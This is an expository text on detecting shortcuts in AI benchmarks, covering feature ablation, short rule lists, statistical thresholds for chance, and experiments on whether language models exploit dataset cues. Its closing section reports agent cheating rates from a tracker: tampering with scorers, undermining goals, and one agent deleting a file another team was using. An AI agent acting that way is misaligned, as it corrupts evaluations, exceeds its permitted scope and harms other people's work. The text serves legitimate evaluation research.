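The simplest way to find out whether a probe needs a feature is to remove it, refit the probe and see how much the score falls. Namjoo and colleagues did this for each of the six features in their TruthfulQA audit, restoring each one before removing the next.

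| Feature removed | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| Number of negations | 62.5% | 0.641 |
| Share of hedging words | 68.0% | 0.707 |
| Number of words | 68.4% | 0.709 |
| Average word length | 68.8% | 0.690 |
| Share of distinct words | 68.9% | 0.718 |
| Opening with a negation | 68.9% | 0.714 |

Only the number of negations matters much for accuracy. Removing it costs 6.4 percentage points, and removing any other feature costs less than one.

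As the last row shows, the probe performs just as well without the opening-negation feature, but only because it can still count negations. Once the negation count is removed, also removing the opening negation lowers the AUC from 0.641 to 0.592. Removing both of two features that carry the same information can hurt performance a lot, even if removing either one alone has no effect. So a researcher who wants to shorten a probe should remove one feature, refit, and test the remaining ones again before removing another.

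Namjoo and colleagues also removed features in groups. Without the three that measure length and word variety, the probe was still 68.5% accurate, so the other half of the features account for nearly all of its accuracy. The AUC fell further, to 0.674, probably because many answers contain no negation or hedge and the remaining features can't rank those answers against one another.

The negation count uses a list of 14 words, which Namjoo and colleagues also tested one at a time. Removing "no" lowered the AUC by 0.055, "not" by 0.025 and "nothing" by 0.022. Removing any of the other 11 words changed it by no more than about 0.001. Adding 13 more words, such as "without" and "rarely", made almost no difference.

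These results suggest a one-line rule that labels an answer true if it contains "no", "not" or "nothing". Based on the published word counts, this rule would be right for 66.8% of the answers if no answer contained more than one of these words. Some true answers surely do, so the real figure is probably a little lower, but the rule might still come within a few points of the six-feature probe's accuracy.

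A researcher can also start with the smallest probe and try larger ones until one succeeds. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a paper on evaluating model judges, uses three probes of increasing size. The smallest uses only the length of a response. The next uses ten simple measurements, such as counts of punctuation marks and the rates of hedges and of words like "always". The largest uses up to 20,000 short sequences of characters. If length alone predicts the labels, the researcher has found the shortcut. If only the largest probe succeeds, the cue is in the wording, perhaps a phrase that one method of generating responses tends to produce, and the researcher still has to find it.

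### Imitating a complex probe with a small tree

When a complex probe works well but no single feature stands out, a researcher can fit a small decision tree to the probe's predictions instead of to the answer key. The key is noisy because answers with the same features can have different labels, whereas the probe always gives them the same prediction. The probe can also label invented items, so the researcher can produce as much data for the tree as they want.

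The tree then needs two scores, one for how often it agrees with the probe and one for how often it matches the key. High agreement doesn't guarantee that the tree is as accurate as the probe. Suppose there are two possible labels, the probe is right 70% of the time, and the tree agrees with it on 90% of items. On the other 10%, exactly one of them is right, so the tree's accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

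Low agreement can also show that a shortcut has no short form. For example, the word-based classifier for SNLI's hypotheses relied on many small cues, so a tree with four or five questions would probably reproduce only some of its predictions. In that case, a researcher can at most report a few of the strongest cues and the share of the score they account for.

### Having a language model propose the rule

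The methods so far need a list of features to start from. Short programs can express a much wider range of rules, but there are too many to try them all. With an alphabet of just ten symbols, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible programs of 20 symbols. A language model can narrow the search by proposing plausible programs, which the researcher tests on data.

In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 tasks in which a hidden rule assigns one of two labels to a string or a number. One task was to recognize prime numbers, and another was to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. For each task, they showed the language model 100 labelled examples and had it write up to five programs. They ran the programs on another 100 examples, kept the one with the fewest errors, and tested it on 10,000 more. The model received no feedback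 from the second 100 examples.

When GPT-5 wrote the programs and could run code, the chosen program was 100% accurate on ten of the 13 tasks. When it couldn't run code, it managed this on only one. Smaller language models that Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned on the same 200 examples stayed close to chance on most tasks. GPT-5 also did worse when it labelled new examples directly instead of writing a program, and never reached 100% even when it could run code.

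Those tasks all have an exact rule, while most benchmark shortcuts only make one answer more likely. Singhal and colleagues' tests on five ordinary data tables are a closer comparison. The proposed programs were more accurate than six standard methods on one table and 0.8 to 1.9 points behind the best method on the other four. The main advantage of this approach for finding benchmark shortcuts may therefore be that people can read the result.

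*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) uses a language model to write and revise a set of rules. It shows the model which examples the current rules get wrong and asks for changes. It accepts a change only if the rules become more precise or their score on separate examples doesn't fall. At the end, it tries removing each rule in turn and drops those the set doesn't need. It can also imitate an existing model by using that model's outputs as labels.

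Kovács and colleagues tested RuleChef on finding personal information in court decisions. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of flagged passages that are right with the share of relevant passages found. Asking the model for rules once produced 31 rules, with an F1 of 74.2 for dates, quantities and case numbers but only 7.4 for names and other information defined by meaning. Revising the rules without checking them on separate examples raised the second score to 38.2 but lowered the first to 63.2, because the new rules tended to fit only the errors the model had seen. With the check, RuleChef scored 83.5 and 44.4 using 36 rules.

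The version that made the most calls to the language model ended with nine rules and scored 81.7 and 47.8. Those nine did about as well as the 36, so most of the 36 weren't necessary. This is only weak evidence that nine is close to the minimum, since results vary from run to run and RuleChef gives no proof like the one CORELS gives.

### Many short rules can fit equally well

Even an exact method may find more than one shortest rule. Suppose that an answer is correct when it has at least one of the cues N, H and S but not all three. The Quine–McCluskey method then finds two shortest rule sets:

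- N without H, or H without S, or S without N
- N without S, or S without H, or H without N

The two rule sets each have three rules and six conditions, and they label every combination identically. But they share no rules, and the data give no reason to prefer either one.

With noisy data, there can be thousands of alternatives, and they don't label every item the same way. Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022), in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, extended CORELS to list all the good rule lists instead of just the best one. Among lists with at most two rules and a default, they found about 23,354 whose error rates on the reoffending data were within 15 percentage points of the best. That margin is generous, but even lists within one point of the best disagreed with it on up to 11% of the cases, and for 29% of the cases at least one of these lists made a different prediction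 from the best list.

The two lists in one pair had no condition in common and disagreed on 32.5% of the cases. The first was 62.5% accurate and used juvenile offences, the current charge and the number of prior offences. The second was 60.9% accurate and used sex, age and past offences.

A short rule is one description of a benchmark's shortcut, and there may be other good ones. A rule about negation might score about as well as a rule about length if the true answers tend to be both negative and short. The rule's score can't show which habit of the writers caused the pattern, or which cue a language model would pick up.

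### Length depends on the available conditions

How short a rule can be depends on the set of conditions that a rule list can use, which Mata and colleagues call its vocabulary. In the TruthfulQA audit, "contains a negation" is a single condition because Namjoo and colleagues had already written a program that looks for 14 words. If the vocabulary contained only individual words, the same rule would need 14 conditions.

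"Choose the odd one out" is a single condition only if there is already a way to tell which option is odd. On the original TruthfulQA, a person or a language model had to judge this, while on the video benchmarks a program compared the options' wording. The two rules have the same name, but they can choose different options, and the one that relies on a language model takes far more computation.

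Including vocabulary size in the measure of a rule's length can make rules more comparable. Picking one condition from a list of eight takes three bits, while picking one from a list of 1,024 takes ten. Singhal and colleagues use a similar count to calculate how accurate a short program must be on new data if it fits all the examples it was chosen on. They multiply the program's length by the logarithm of the number of available symbols. For one program and 100,000 examples, the guaranteed accuracy was 99.5% when they measured length in characters and 99.8% in Python's basic units, such as names and operators.

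The bit count covers only choosing a symbol, not computing what it stands for. If "odd one out" is one of 1,024 conditions, choosing it takes ten bits, the same as "contains 'no'", even if applying it requires a language model.

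## When does a short rule count against a benchmark?

A high score from a short rule is evidence against a benchmark only if the score isn't luck and the rule finds the answers without the ability that people take the score to measure. Luck is a real risk when a program tries millions of rules. Applying the rules of Sudoku solves every Sudoku puzzle, but that isn't a flaw in a Sudoku test, because applying them is the ability people take the test to measure.

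### Luck in a long search

The two-option version of TruthfulQA has 790 questions. A rule unrelated to the answers will score about 50% on it, but the best of 10,000 such rules will typically score about 57%. On a benchmark with only 100 questions, the best of the 10,000 will typically score about 69%.

A simple formula gives the score that luck is unlikely to exceed. Suppose a researcher tries *M* rules on *n* two-option items and accepts a probability *d* of a false alarm. With probability at least 1 − *d*, no rule whose true accuracy is 50% will score more than

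50% + √(ln(*M*/*d*) / (2*n*))

A single rule beats 50% by a margin *t* with probability at most e<sup>−2*nt*²</sup>. The probability that at least one of *M* rules does so is at most *M* times that bound. Setting *M*e<sup>−2*nt*²</sup> equal to *d* and solving for *t* gives the square root above. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) derives a more general version called the Occam's Razor bound.

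With 10,000 rules and a 5% risk of a false alarm, ln(*M*/*d*) is ln(200,000), or about 12.2. For 790 items, the margin is √(12.2/1,580), or 8.8 points, so the threshold is 58.8%. For 100 items, the threshold is 74.7%.

| Rules tried | 100 items | 790 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2% | 54.4% | 51.2% |
| 100 | 69.5% | 56.9% | 51.9% |
| 10,000 | 74.7% | 58.8% | 52.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 79.0% | 60.3% | 52.9% |

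The number of items matters much more than the number of rules, *M*, because the formula uses only the logarithm of *M*. Luck can easily explain a score of 65% on a benchmark with 100 items, but it can't plausibly explain that score on a benchmark with thousands.

*M* has to include every rule the search could have returned, and the researcher has to settle the list before looking at the items. If someone reads through TruthfulQA, notices that many true answers begin with "no", and scores that rule on the same questions, they can't set *M* to 1, because a different chance pattern in the data would have led them to a different rule. The items also have to be independent, so ten rewordings of one claim shouldn't count as ten items. The rules don't have to be independent, but if many are nearly identical, the threshold is higher than it needs to be.

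Langford's version also allows a lower threshold for shorter rules. If a rule takes *b* bits to write down, *b* ln 2 + ln(1/*d*) replaces ln(*M*/*d*). On 790 items, the threshold is 57.9% for a ten-bit rule and 62.3% for a 30-bit rule. The same score is stronger evidence when it comes from a shorter rule, as long as the researcher chose the language for writing rules before seeing the data.

Overall accuracy can hide a strong pattern if a rule applies to only a few items. Labelling a TruthfulQA answer true if it contains "no" is right for 59.2% of the answers, barely above the 58.8% threshold, because most answers don't contain the word. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a test that counts only the places where a word occurs:

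*z* = (*p* − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / √(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of occurrences, *p* is the share of them with a given label, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the share expected by chance. In TruthfulQA, 195 of the 244 answers with "no" are true, which gives a *z* of 9.3. The *z* is 7.8 for "nothing" (61 out of 61) and only 1.6 for "doesn't" (five out of six). Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI and allowed a 1% risk of even one false alarm, which requires a *z* of about 5. By that standard, the patterns for "no" and "nothing" are real, while the one for "doesn't" could be chance.

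A pattern can be real and still be nearly useless for guessing the label. In SNLI, which has three labels, a word that occurs 10,000 times passes the significance test if 35.7% of its occurrences have the same label, instead of the expected 33.3%. The two words with the highest *z* for the neutral label were "for" and "to".

### Held-out items

Researchers usually guard against luck by searching for a rule on some of the questions and scoring it on the rest. If a researcher splits the 790 questions in half and tests one rule on the second half, *M* is 1 and the threshold on those 395 questions is 56.2%. This is lower than the 58.8% for a search through 10,000 rules on all 790, but the search has only half as many questions to learn from. If the researcher tests five rules on the second half, the threshold is 57.6%.

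The protection weakens if the researcher keeps going back to the held-out items. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* warns that choosing each new analysis in response to earlier results can easily produce a rule that fits only those items. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives an extreme example, in which someone generates random rules, keeps those that score above 50% on the held-out items, and lets them vote on each answer. With 790 random rules and 790 items, the vote will score about 71% on those items but do no better than chance on new ones. The threshold for 791 rules chosen in advance is only 58%, but it doesn't apply to the vote because nobody could have specified which rules would vote before seeing the results.

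A researcher who adjusts a list of negation words after seeing each held-out score is doing a milder version of this. The harm may be small. The textbook describes new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every model scored lower on the new images, but the models that had done better on the old images still did better on the new ones. However, the researchers who made those models were trying to build image classifiers, and a deliberate search for the highest-scoring shortcut could overfit more.

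Cross-validation uses the data more efficiently, but Langford noted that only weak general guarantees were known for it. The label-swapping test that Namjoo and colleagues ran on TruthfulQA is a good alternative because it shows how well the same procedure does when there is no pattern to find.

Held-out items can't show whether a rule is a shortcut, because they share any pattern that runs through the whole benchmark.

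### Items on which the rule and the task disagree

Some tasks have short, correct solutions. Checking whether the last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 scores 100% on a test of whether numbers are even, and it isn't a shortcut because it is a correct way to do the task.

To tell a shortcut from a solution, a researcher can look for disagreement items, where the rule's answer differs from the one the intended task requires. The last-digit rule has none, but they are easy to write for "choose the shorter answer". For example, if the options for the capital of Australia are Sydney and Canberra, the rule gives Sydney, which is wrong. In 131 TruthfulQA-style pairs, Namjoo and colleagues gave the negations and extra length to the false answers, which made the pairs disagreement items for their probe.

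When there are two possible answers and the answer key is correct, a rule's score also gives the share of the benchmark's existing items on which the rule and the key disagree. The length rule for HaluEval's question-answering part scores 93.3%, so it disagrees with the key on 6.7% of items. Only those items can distinguish a model that recognizes hallucinations from one that counts characters.

A short rule can match a benchmark's answer key without doing the task if the key represents the task poorly. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks in which a model reads the record of an AI agent's failed attempt at a task and has to find the step that caused the failure. In τ-bench, one source of such records, the researchers could verify a decisive step by replaying the attempt in only 11.1% of failures. The rest are labeled by a convention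 that nearly always picks the step at which the agent gave up. If most failures in a benchmark are labeled this way, a rule that always picks the last step will rarely be marked wrong. In the verified failures, the decisive step tends to be in the middle, and the best rule based on position does little better than random guessing.

Disagreement items are harder to interpret when the test-taker is a model instead of a known rule. In natural language inference, a rule might be to answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. This rule fails on the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) tested the model RoBERTa-large on two sets of items with high word overlap and no entailment. The model got 93.6% right on items from MultiNLI but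 only 56.2% on HANS, a set written to defeat the overlap rule. Many HANS items also depend on grammar that is rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice. A low score on disagreement items may therefore mean that the model used the rule, or that the items were hard for another reason.

### Should a single word ever predict the answer?

Gardner and colleagues propose a much stricter standard. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no single feature should give any information about the label. If there are two labels, both should be equally likely whichever word a text contains. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems.

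Gardner and colleagues' main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain it are positive, but a competent reader wouldn't rely on the word alone, because it might follow "not" or be sarcastic. The researchers accept that the word is useful for sorting real reviews. They object to relying on it only when the purpose is to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

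They also show how a habit among writers creates such correlations. Suppose a writer thinks of positive and negative sentences with "amazing" equally often but discards a fraction *r* of the negative ones. Positive sentences then make up 1/(2 − *r*) of those that remain, or 67% if the writer discards half of the negative ones. Collecting more sentences in the same way doesn't reduce the bias.

Eisenstein (2022) replies in *Informativeness and Invariance* that words can predict labels even without any bias. His example uses simple reviews saying that a pizza "is" or "isn't" "delicious" or "disappointing". Suppose that half the reviews are positive, and that one in ten reviews of each kind uses "isn't". The word "isn't" then gives no information about the label, but 90% of the reviews with "delicious" are positive. Writers could balance "delicious" by expressing 90% of the negative reviews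 as "isn't delicious", but then 90% of the reviews with "isn't" would be negative. Both words are uninformative only if exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones use "isn't", which is not how people ordinarily write.

Eisenstein concludes that deciding which correlations matter takes knowledge of the subject. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" will predict a positive review, but changing "pizza" to "movie" usually leaves the sentiment the same, and other reviewers may dislike pizza. Changing "amazing" to "greasy" does alter the sentiment, and it is hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" to mean something bad. He would remove correlations like the one with "pizza".

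Joshi and colleagues call a feature necessary if changing it would probably change the label, and sufficient if adding it would probably produce the label. In a film review, the director's name is neither. In natural language inference, the word "not" is often necessary, but it isn't sufficient, because the rest of the sentence also matters. On TruthfulQA, padding an answer with extra words doesn't make it true or false, so any link between length and truth is a flaw in how the answers were written. But deleting "not" from "cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" makes it false. A good test-taker has to pay attention to negation, so the only problem is that a test-taker can also score well by looking at negation alone.

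Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that if a single word's correlation with a label is suspect, so are the correlations of word pairs and eventually of every combination that carries meaning. For example, a model could learn that "very good" is positive and then misread "not very good". They also argue that many correlations are worth learning, for instance that people are usually happy to receive a gift. This objection is stronger for training data, which a model is supposed to learn from, than for a benchmark that only tests it.

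Gardner and colleagues make an exception for one correlation because it comes from English grammar. In some sentences, a reader has to decide whether a phrase belongs to the verb, as in "ate spaghetti with forks", or to the noun, as in "ate spaghetti with meatballs". After "have", a phrase beginning with "of" almost always belongs to the noun. They don't count this correlation as an artifact, so their test helps find correlations but doesn't show which ones are flaws.

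### Judging a pattern by its effect

The same dispute arises over TruthfulQA. One could argue that the negation pattern isn't a flaw, because "no" is often the natural answer to a question about a misconception.

Brown and colleagues define shortcuts "by their effect on the evaluation task, not their origin". In their work on image benchmarks, a pattern is a shortcut if it makes the image unnecessary in a task meant to test vision. In one of their examples, questions ask which of two objects is closer to a desk, and the answer is often "lamp". This may be because lamps stand near desks in most rooms, or because the developers happened to choose such rooms. The pattern is a shortcut in either case, since a model can use it to answer without looking at the image.

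Eisenstein's distinction is based on where a pattern comes from, which helps predict whether a model that relies on the pattern will fail elsewhere. This definition is for judging a benchmark, where what matters is whether a score is evidence of the ability being tested. A robot that expects lamps near desks will often be right in real rooms, but its benchmark score still isn't evidence that it can see.

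Whether a short rule counts against a benchmark depends on what people claim the score measures. Namjoo and colleagues argue that the wording of a general truthfulness test shouldn't reveal so much about the answers. This is less of a problem if the claim is only that a model avoids popular misconceptions, since doubting strange claims is part of that skill. Even then, a model that denies everything would do well without knowing which claims are false. Questions with surprising true answers, such as whether bananas are slightly radioactive, would help distinguish that model from a well-informed one.

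### Why a failed probe doesn't clear a benchmark

A probe that scores close to chance is only weak evidence that a benchmark has no shortcuts. On a small benchmark, the low score may be due to bad luck. If the probe gets 52 of 100 two-option items right, its true accuracy could be as high as 64%, allowing a 5% risk of error.

A larger benchmark doesn't solve the problem if the probe can't see the pattern. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* demonstrates this by adding code words to SNLI. Each premise gets the code word A, C or E, each hypothesis gets B, D or F, and the combination gives the label:

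| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in the premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so a probe that reads only the premise or only the hypothesis can't use the code. Anyone who sees both sentences can use this table to get every item right without understanding either one.

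The paper also reports a less artificial case in the original SNLI. A BERT-based classifier labelled 70.1% of the items correctly from the hypotheses alone, and 74.6% when the researchers also gave it the last noun of the premise. The gain of 4.5 points equals 15% of the items it had missed from the hypotheses alone. For example, it wrongly predicted "entailment" for the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", but correctly predicted "contradiction" when it was also given the word "camera". In similar training items, children were smiling at cameras.

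The researchers call this an artifact, although people do tend to smile at cameras. It is a shortcut by Brown and colleagues' standard because the classifier identified the label without using the premise's description of what the boy was doing.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in natural language inference datasets and models, repeats the earlier warning that a dataset may still contain cues even if a model given only part of the input scores near chance.

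Running more probes helps, but nobody can list every shortcut in advance. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* points out that anyone who could write down all the necessary tests would already have a set of rules that solves the task. A researcher whose probes find no shortcut can report which features and parts of the items the probes covered, and how large a shortcut the probes could have missed.

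## Do language models use the shortcuts that benchmarks contain?

Experiments so far suggest that recent language models can use the cues in benchmark items but often don't need them when they see the whole item. Training on similar items can teach a model the cues. AI agents differ widely in how often they cheat.

Most of the experiments use one of three methods. The easiest is correlation across items, which needs only the answers a model has already given. Suppose the right answer on a quiz is usually the shorter one. The researcher compares the model's accuracy on items where the shorter answer is right with its accuracy on the rest. A model that uses length should do better on the first group, but those items may also be easier for other reasons.

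Another method is to remove the cue, in this case by rewriting the answers to equal length. If the score falls, the rewriting caused the fall, but it may have done so by making the items harder in some other way.

The researcher can also reverse the cue by making the longer answer right instead of the shorter one. A model that keeps choosing the shorter answer will then score below chance. Difficulty alone can't easily explain such a score, because a model that finds the items too hard and guesses would score about chance. If the test includes both versions of every item, a model that follows only the cue gets one right and the other wrong, for a score of 50%. Niven and Kao used such a balanced test to show that BERT had succeeded on a test of argument by relying on words such as "not".

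### Do models do better on predictable items?

For each of 44 language models from 11 developers, Pacchiardi and colleagues compared accuracy on the items that a simple text classifier got right with accuracy on the items it got wrong. They used the nine benchmarks whose answers their classifiers could predict to some degree.

For each developer, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing an advantage at least as large as the one observed if its models really did no better on the predictable items. They then adjusted the p-values because testing 11 developers makes it more likely that at least one will show a large advantage by chance. None of the adjusted values was below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The values were 0.06 for Meta and OpenAI, 0.09 for Mistral AI and Writer, 0.16 for Anthropic, 0.20 for Aleph Alpha, and above 0.5 for the other five developers,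 including Google and Cohere.

Pacchiardi and colleagues call the advantage small and acknowledge that the predictable items may be easier. They doubt this explanation because only some developers' models showed the pattern. However, each of the five developers with the highest p-values had only two models in the study, and many developers' models were tested on only five of the benchmarks, so the test could easily have missed an advantage. The pattern could also arise if a model and a classifier both tend to give the most common answer, since they would then get the same items right.

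Balepur and colleagues had ten models answer the complete items and found no such advantage on those that BenchMarker's shortcut check flagged. With all 12 benchmarks pooled, the models' average accuracy was 77% on both flagged and unflagged items. When each benchmark counted equally, it was 73% on flagged items and 77% on unflagged ones. On TruthfulQA, it was 60% on flagged items and 78% on unflagged ones.

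This is evidence against heavy use of the shortcuts, but an effect could again be hidden if the flagged items are harder. The audit flags an item only if its question is hard to guess from the options, and such questions may also be harder to answer. Removing the flagged items did not change the ranking of the ten models, but neither did removing the same number of items at random.

### TruthfulQA with and without the extra options

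TruthfulQA's false answers include many variations on the same myth because the benchmark began with open-ended questions, and the developers wanted a wide range of reference answers to compare responses with. In the original multiple-choice test, a program calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer and took the most probable one as the model's choice. Later users began showing models all the options together and asking for one, so a model can pick the odd one out.

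When the developers released the two-option version in January 2025, they compared models' scores on it and the original version. The scores were very similar, and nearly all the models did better with two options. The developers argued that if the extra options helped, capable models would have done better on the original version.

Nearly all the models did worse on the original version than on the two-option version, so they probably weren't choosing the odd one out every time they didn't know the answer. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers. If it guesses the rest at random, it scores 80% with two options and 69% on the original version, where random guesses are right about 22% of the time. If it instead chooses the odd one out on the original version, and this works 73% of the time, as it did in TurnTrout's analysis, it scores 89%, which is higher than its two-option score.

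But they may have used it some of the time. If the model's guesses on the original version were right 40% of the time, nearly twice the rate for random guessing, it would score 76%, still below the 80% it scored with two options. The comparison also can't detect cues that both versions contain, such as the tendency of true answers to include "no" or "nothing". The developers recommended switching to the new version anyway, because future models might exploit the old one.

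### The same options with a different question

In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested whether models ignore the question when they have it. They paired questions that have the same two options but different right answers. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "the rain", and each is the right answer to one question. A model that chooses from the options alone can't do better than chance over the pair.

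The pairs came from 7,611 existing questions about science and common sense. Two questions could form a pair if the right answer to each closely matched a wrong option of the other. An algorithm then chose as many pairs as possible without using a question twice, which produced a test of 820 questions.

Twelve models ranked almost the same on this test as on the original questions. Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.88 when the prompt included five solved examples and 0.91 when it included ten. This means that about three or four of the 66 pairs of models switched order.

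No model dropped markedly in the ranking, as one would have if its rank had depended on cues in the options. But the ranking would also have stayed much the same if all 12 models had relied on the cues equally. The result therefore shows that the cues didn't determine which model came first, but they may still have raised the scores. The models, which included Llama 2 and Mistral, are also much weaker than current ones.

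Even so, many of these models had beaten random guessing on the original questions when they saw only the options. Balepur and Rudinger point out that a model that can answer an item without the question may still use the question when it is given. So subtracting a model's options-only score from its full score doesn't show how much of the full score comes from shortcuts.

A large gap between a model's scores with and without the questions shows that the model needs the question for many items. Balepur and colleagues tested 12 models both ways and found large gaps on ARC and MMLU. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored nearly as well without the question as with it when they answered immediately. Cues in the options could therefore account for much of their scores on that benchmark. The gaps widened when the models reasoned before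 answering.

### Deleting the words that carry the cue

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models on natural language inference items with some of the words missing. They measured how much of its above-chance performance a model keeps:

*R* = 100 × (*s*<sub>changed</sub> − *c*) / (*s*<sub>original</sub> − *c*)

Here *s* is the model's accuracy on the changed or original items, and *c* is the accuracy expected by chance. With three labels, *c* is one third, so a model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% keeps about 65% of its above-chance performance.

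A person would find many of these items impossible to label without the nouns. The seven models that answered without reasoning first kept between 36% and 70% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI. They kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, which has fewer cues because its writers had to produce items that fooled strong models. Grok 4.7, which always reasons before answering, kept similar amounts on both (43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI), though it was tested on only 400 items from each.

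The researchers tested whether cues in the hypotheses explained the results on MultiNLI by separating out the items that a simple classifier could label from the hypothesis alone. When nouns were missing, the accuracy of three models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.8-27B and two versions of OLMo 3, fell by 2.0 to 7.5 points less on these items than on the others.

The advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the nouns and verbs, which removed cue words such as "not" and "never". Accuracy then fell by 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the predictable items than on the rest. The predictable items had more accuracy to lose, since the larger OLMo model had started at 93.6% on them and 87.4% on the rest. But if they were simply easier, they should have kept some of their advantage whichever words were removed.

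The evidence from other models was weaker. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the predictable items when the nouns were missing, the opposite of what would be expected if it relied on cues. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference.

MultiNLI is old and widely copied, so models might also have memorized some of it. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created 368 new items, mostly from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Two other language models wrote hypotheses for most of them, either in the style of MultiNLI or with instructions to avoid its known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. The table shows each model's accuracy on the complete items, then the share of its above-chance performance that remained after the deletions.

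| Model | Complete, with cues | Complete, cues avoided | No nouns, with cues | No nouns, cues avoided | Only nouns and verbs, with cues | Only nouns and verbs, cues avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 97.3% | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4% | 98.0% | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2% | 94.6% | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8% | 98.0% | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
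| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 94.6% | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4% | 96.6% | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2% | 93.2% | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2% | 93.9% | 50% | 42% | – | – |

When nouns were removed, every model kept more of its performance on the items with cues than on those without. When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested kept more on the items without cues. The models can't have memorized these items, so this is good evidence that all of them can use the cues, including those that showed no sign of using them on MultiNLI itself.

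The deletions leave a model with little information besides the cues, though. On the complete items, accuracy was only 0.8 to 5.0 points lower when the writers had avoided the cues, so the models could usually label an item correctly without them. The difference may also have other causes, since the hypotheses without cues were longer. The new items were easy, and models might depend more on cues when the inference is harder.

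Models can answer questions with text missing without using a shortcut in the wording. The researchers also deleted the evidence passages from BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no biomedical questions. Models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, although a simple classifier couldn't predict the answers to recent questions from their wording. The most likely explanation is that the models had already learned the biology.

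### Learning a shortcut from similar items

Brown and colleagues tested whether a model would learn a benchmark's patterns during training. They made 10,000 questions using the procedure that produced VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding in videos, but drew them from separate videos. They then fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that accepts video, on these questions and tested it on VSI-Bench with and without the benchmark's videos.

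| | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7% | 25.9% | 10.8 points |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 points |
| Gain | 20.4 points | 18.8 points | 1.6 points |

If the training had mainly taught the model to understand videos better, its score should have risen much more with video than without. Brown and colleagues conclude that the model learned patterns that helped it equally in both conditions.

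The experiment shows that the fine-tuned model can use shortcuts when it has no video. The similar gains suggest that it also used them when it had the video, but the model could instead have learned to guess when the video is missing and rely more on the video when it is there. Testing it on videos that contradict the usual patterns, such as one with an unusually small refrigerator, would help distinguish these explanations.

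The result also shows how a shortcut can start to matter after a benchmark's release. Before the training, LLaVA-Video-7B scored lower without the video than it would have by always giving the most common answer (34.0%). A developer who trains a model on similar questions to improve its spatial understanding could raise its score by 20 points without improving that understanding much.

### How often do agents cheat?

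On a multiple-choice test, researchers have to infer from scores how a model chose its answers. When an AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands and editing files, it leaves a record that a reviewer can check directly for cheating.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes cheating rates for 20 models. A model's rate is the share of runs in which its agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. The table gives the rates for nine of the models.

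| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The models faced the same scenarios, so the opportunity to cheat is weak evidence that a particular model will take it. Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

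Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than benchmark shortcuts. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using. A model's cheating rate therefore doesn't show how much cheating would raise its score on an ordinary benchmark.

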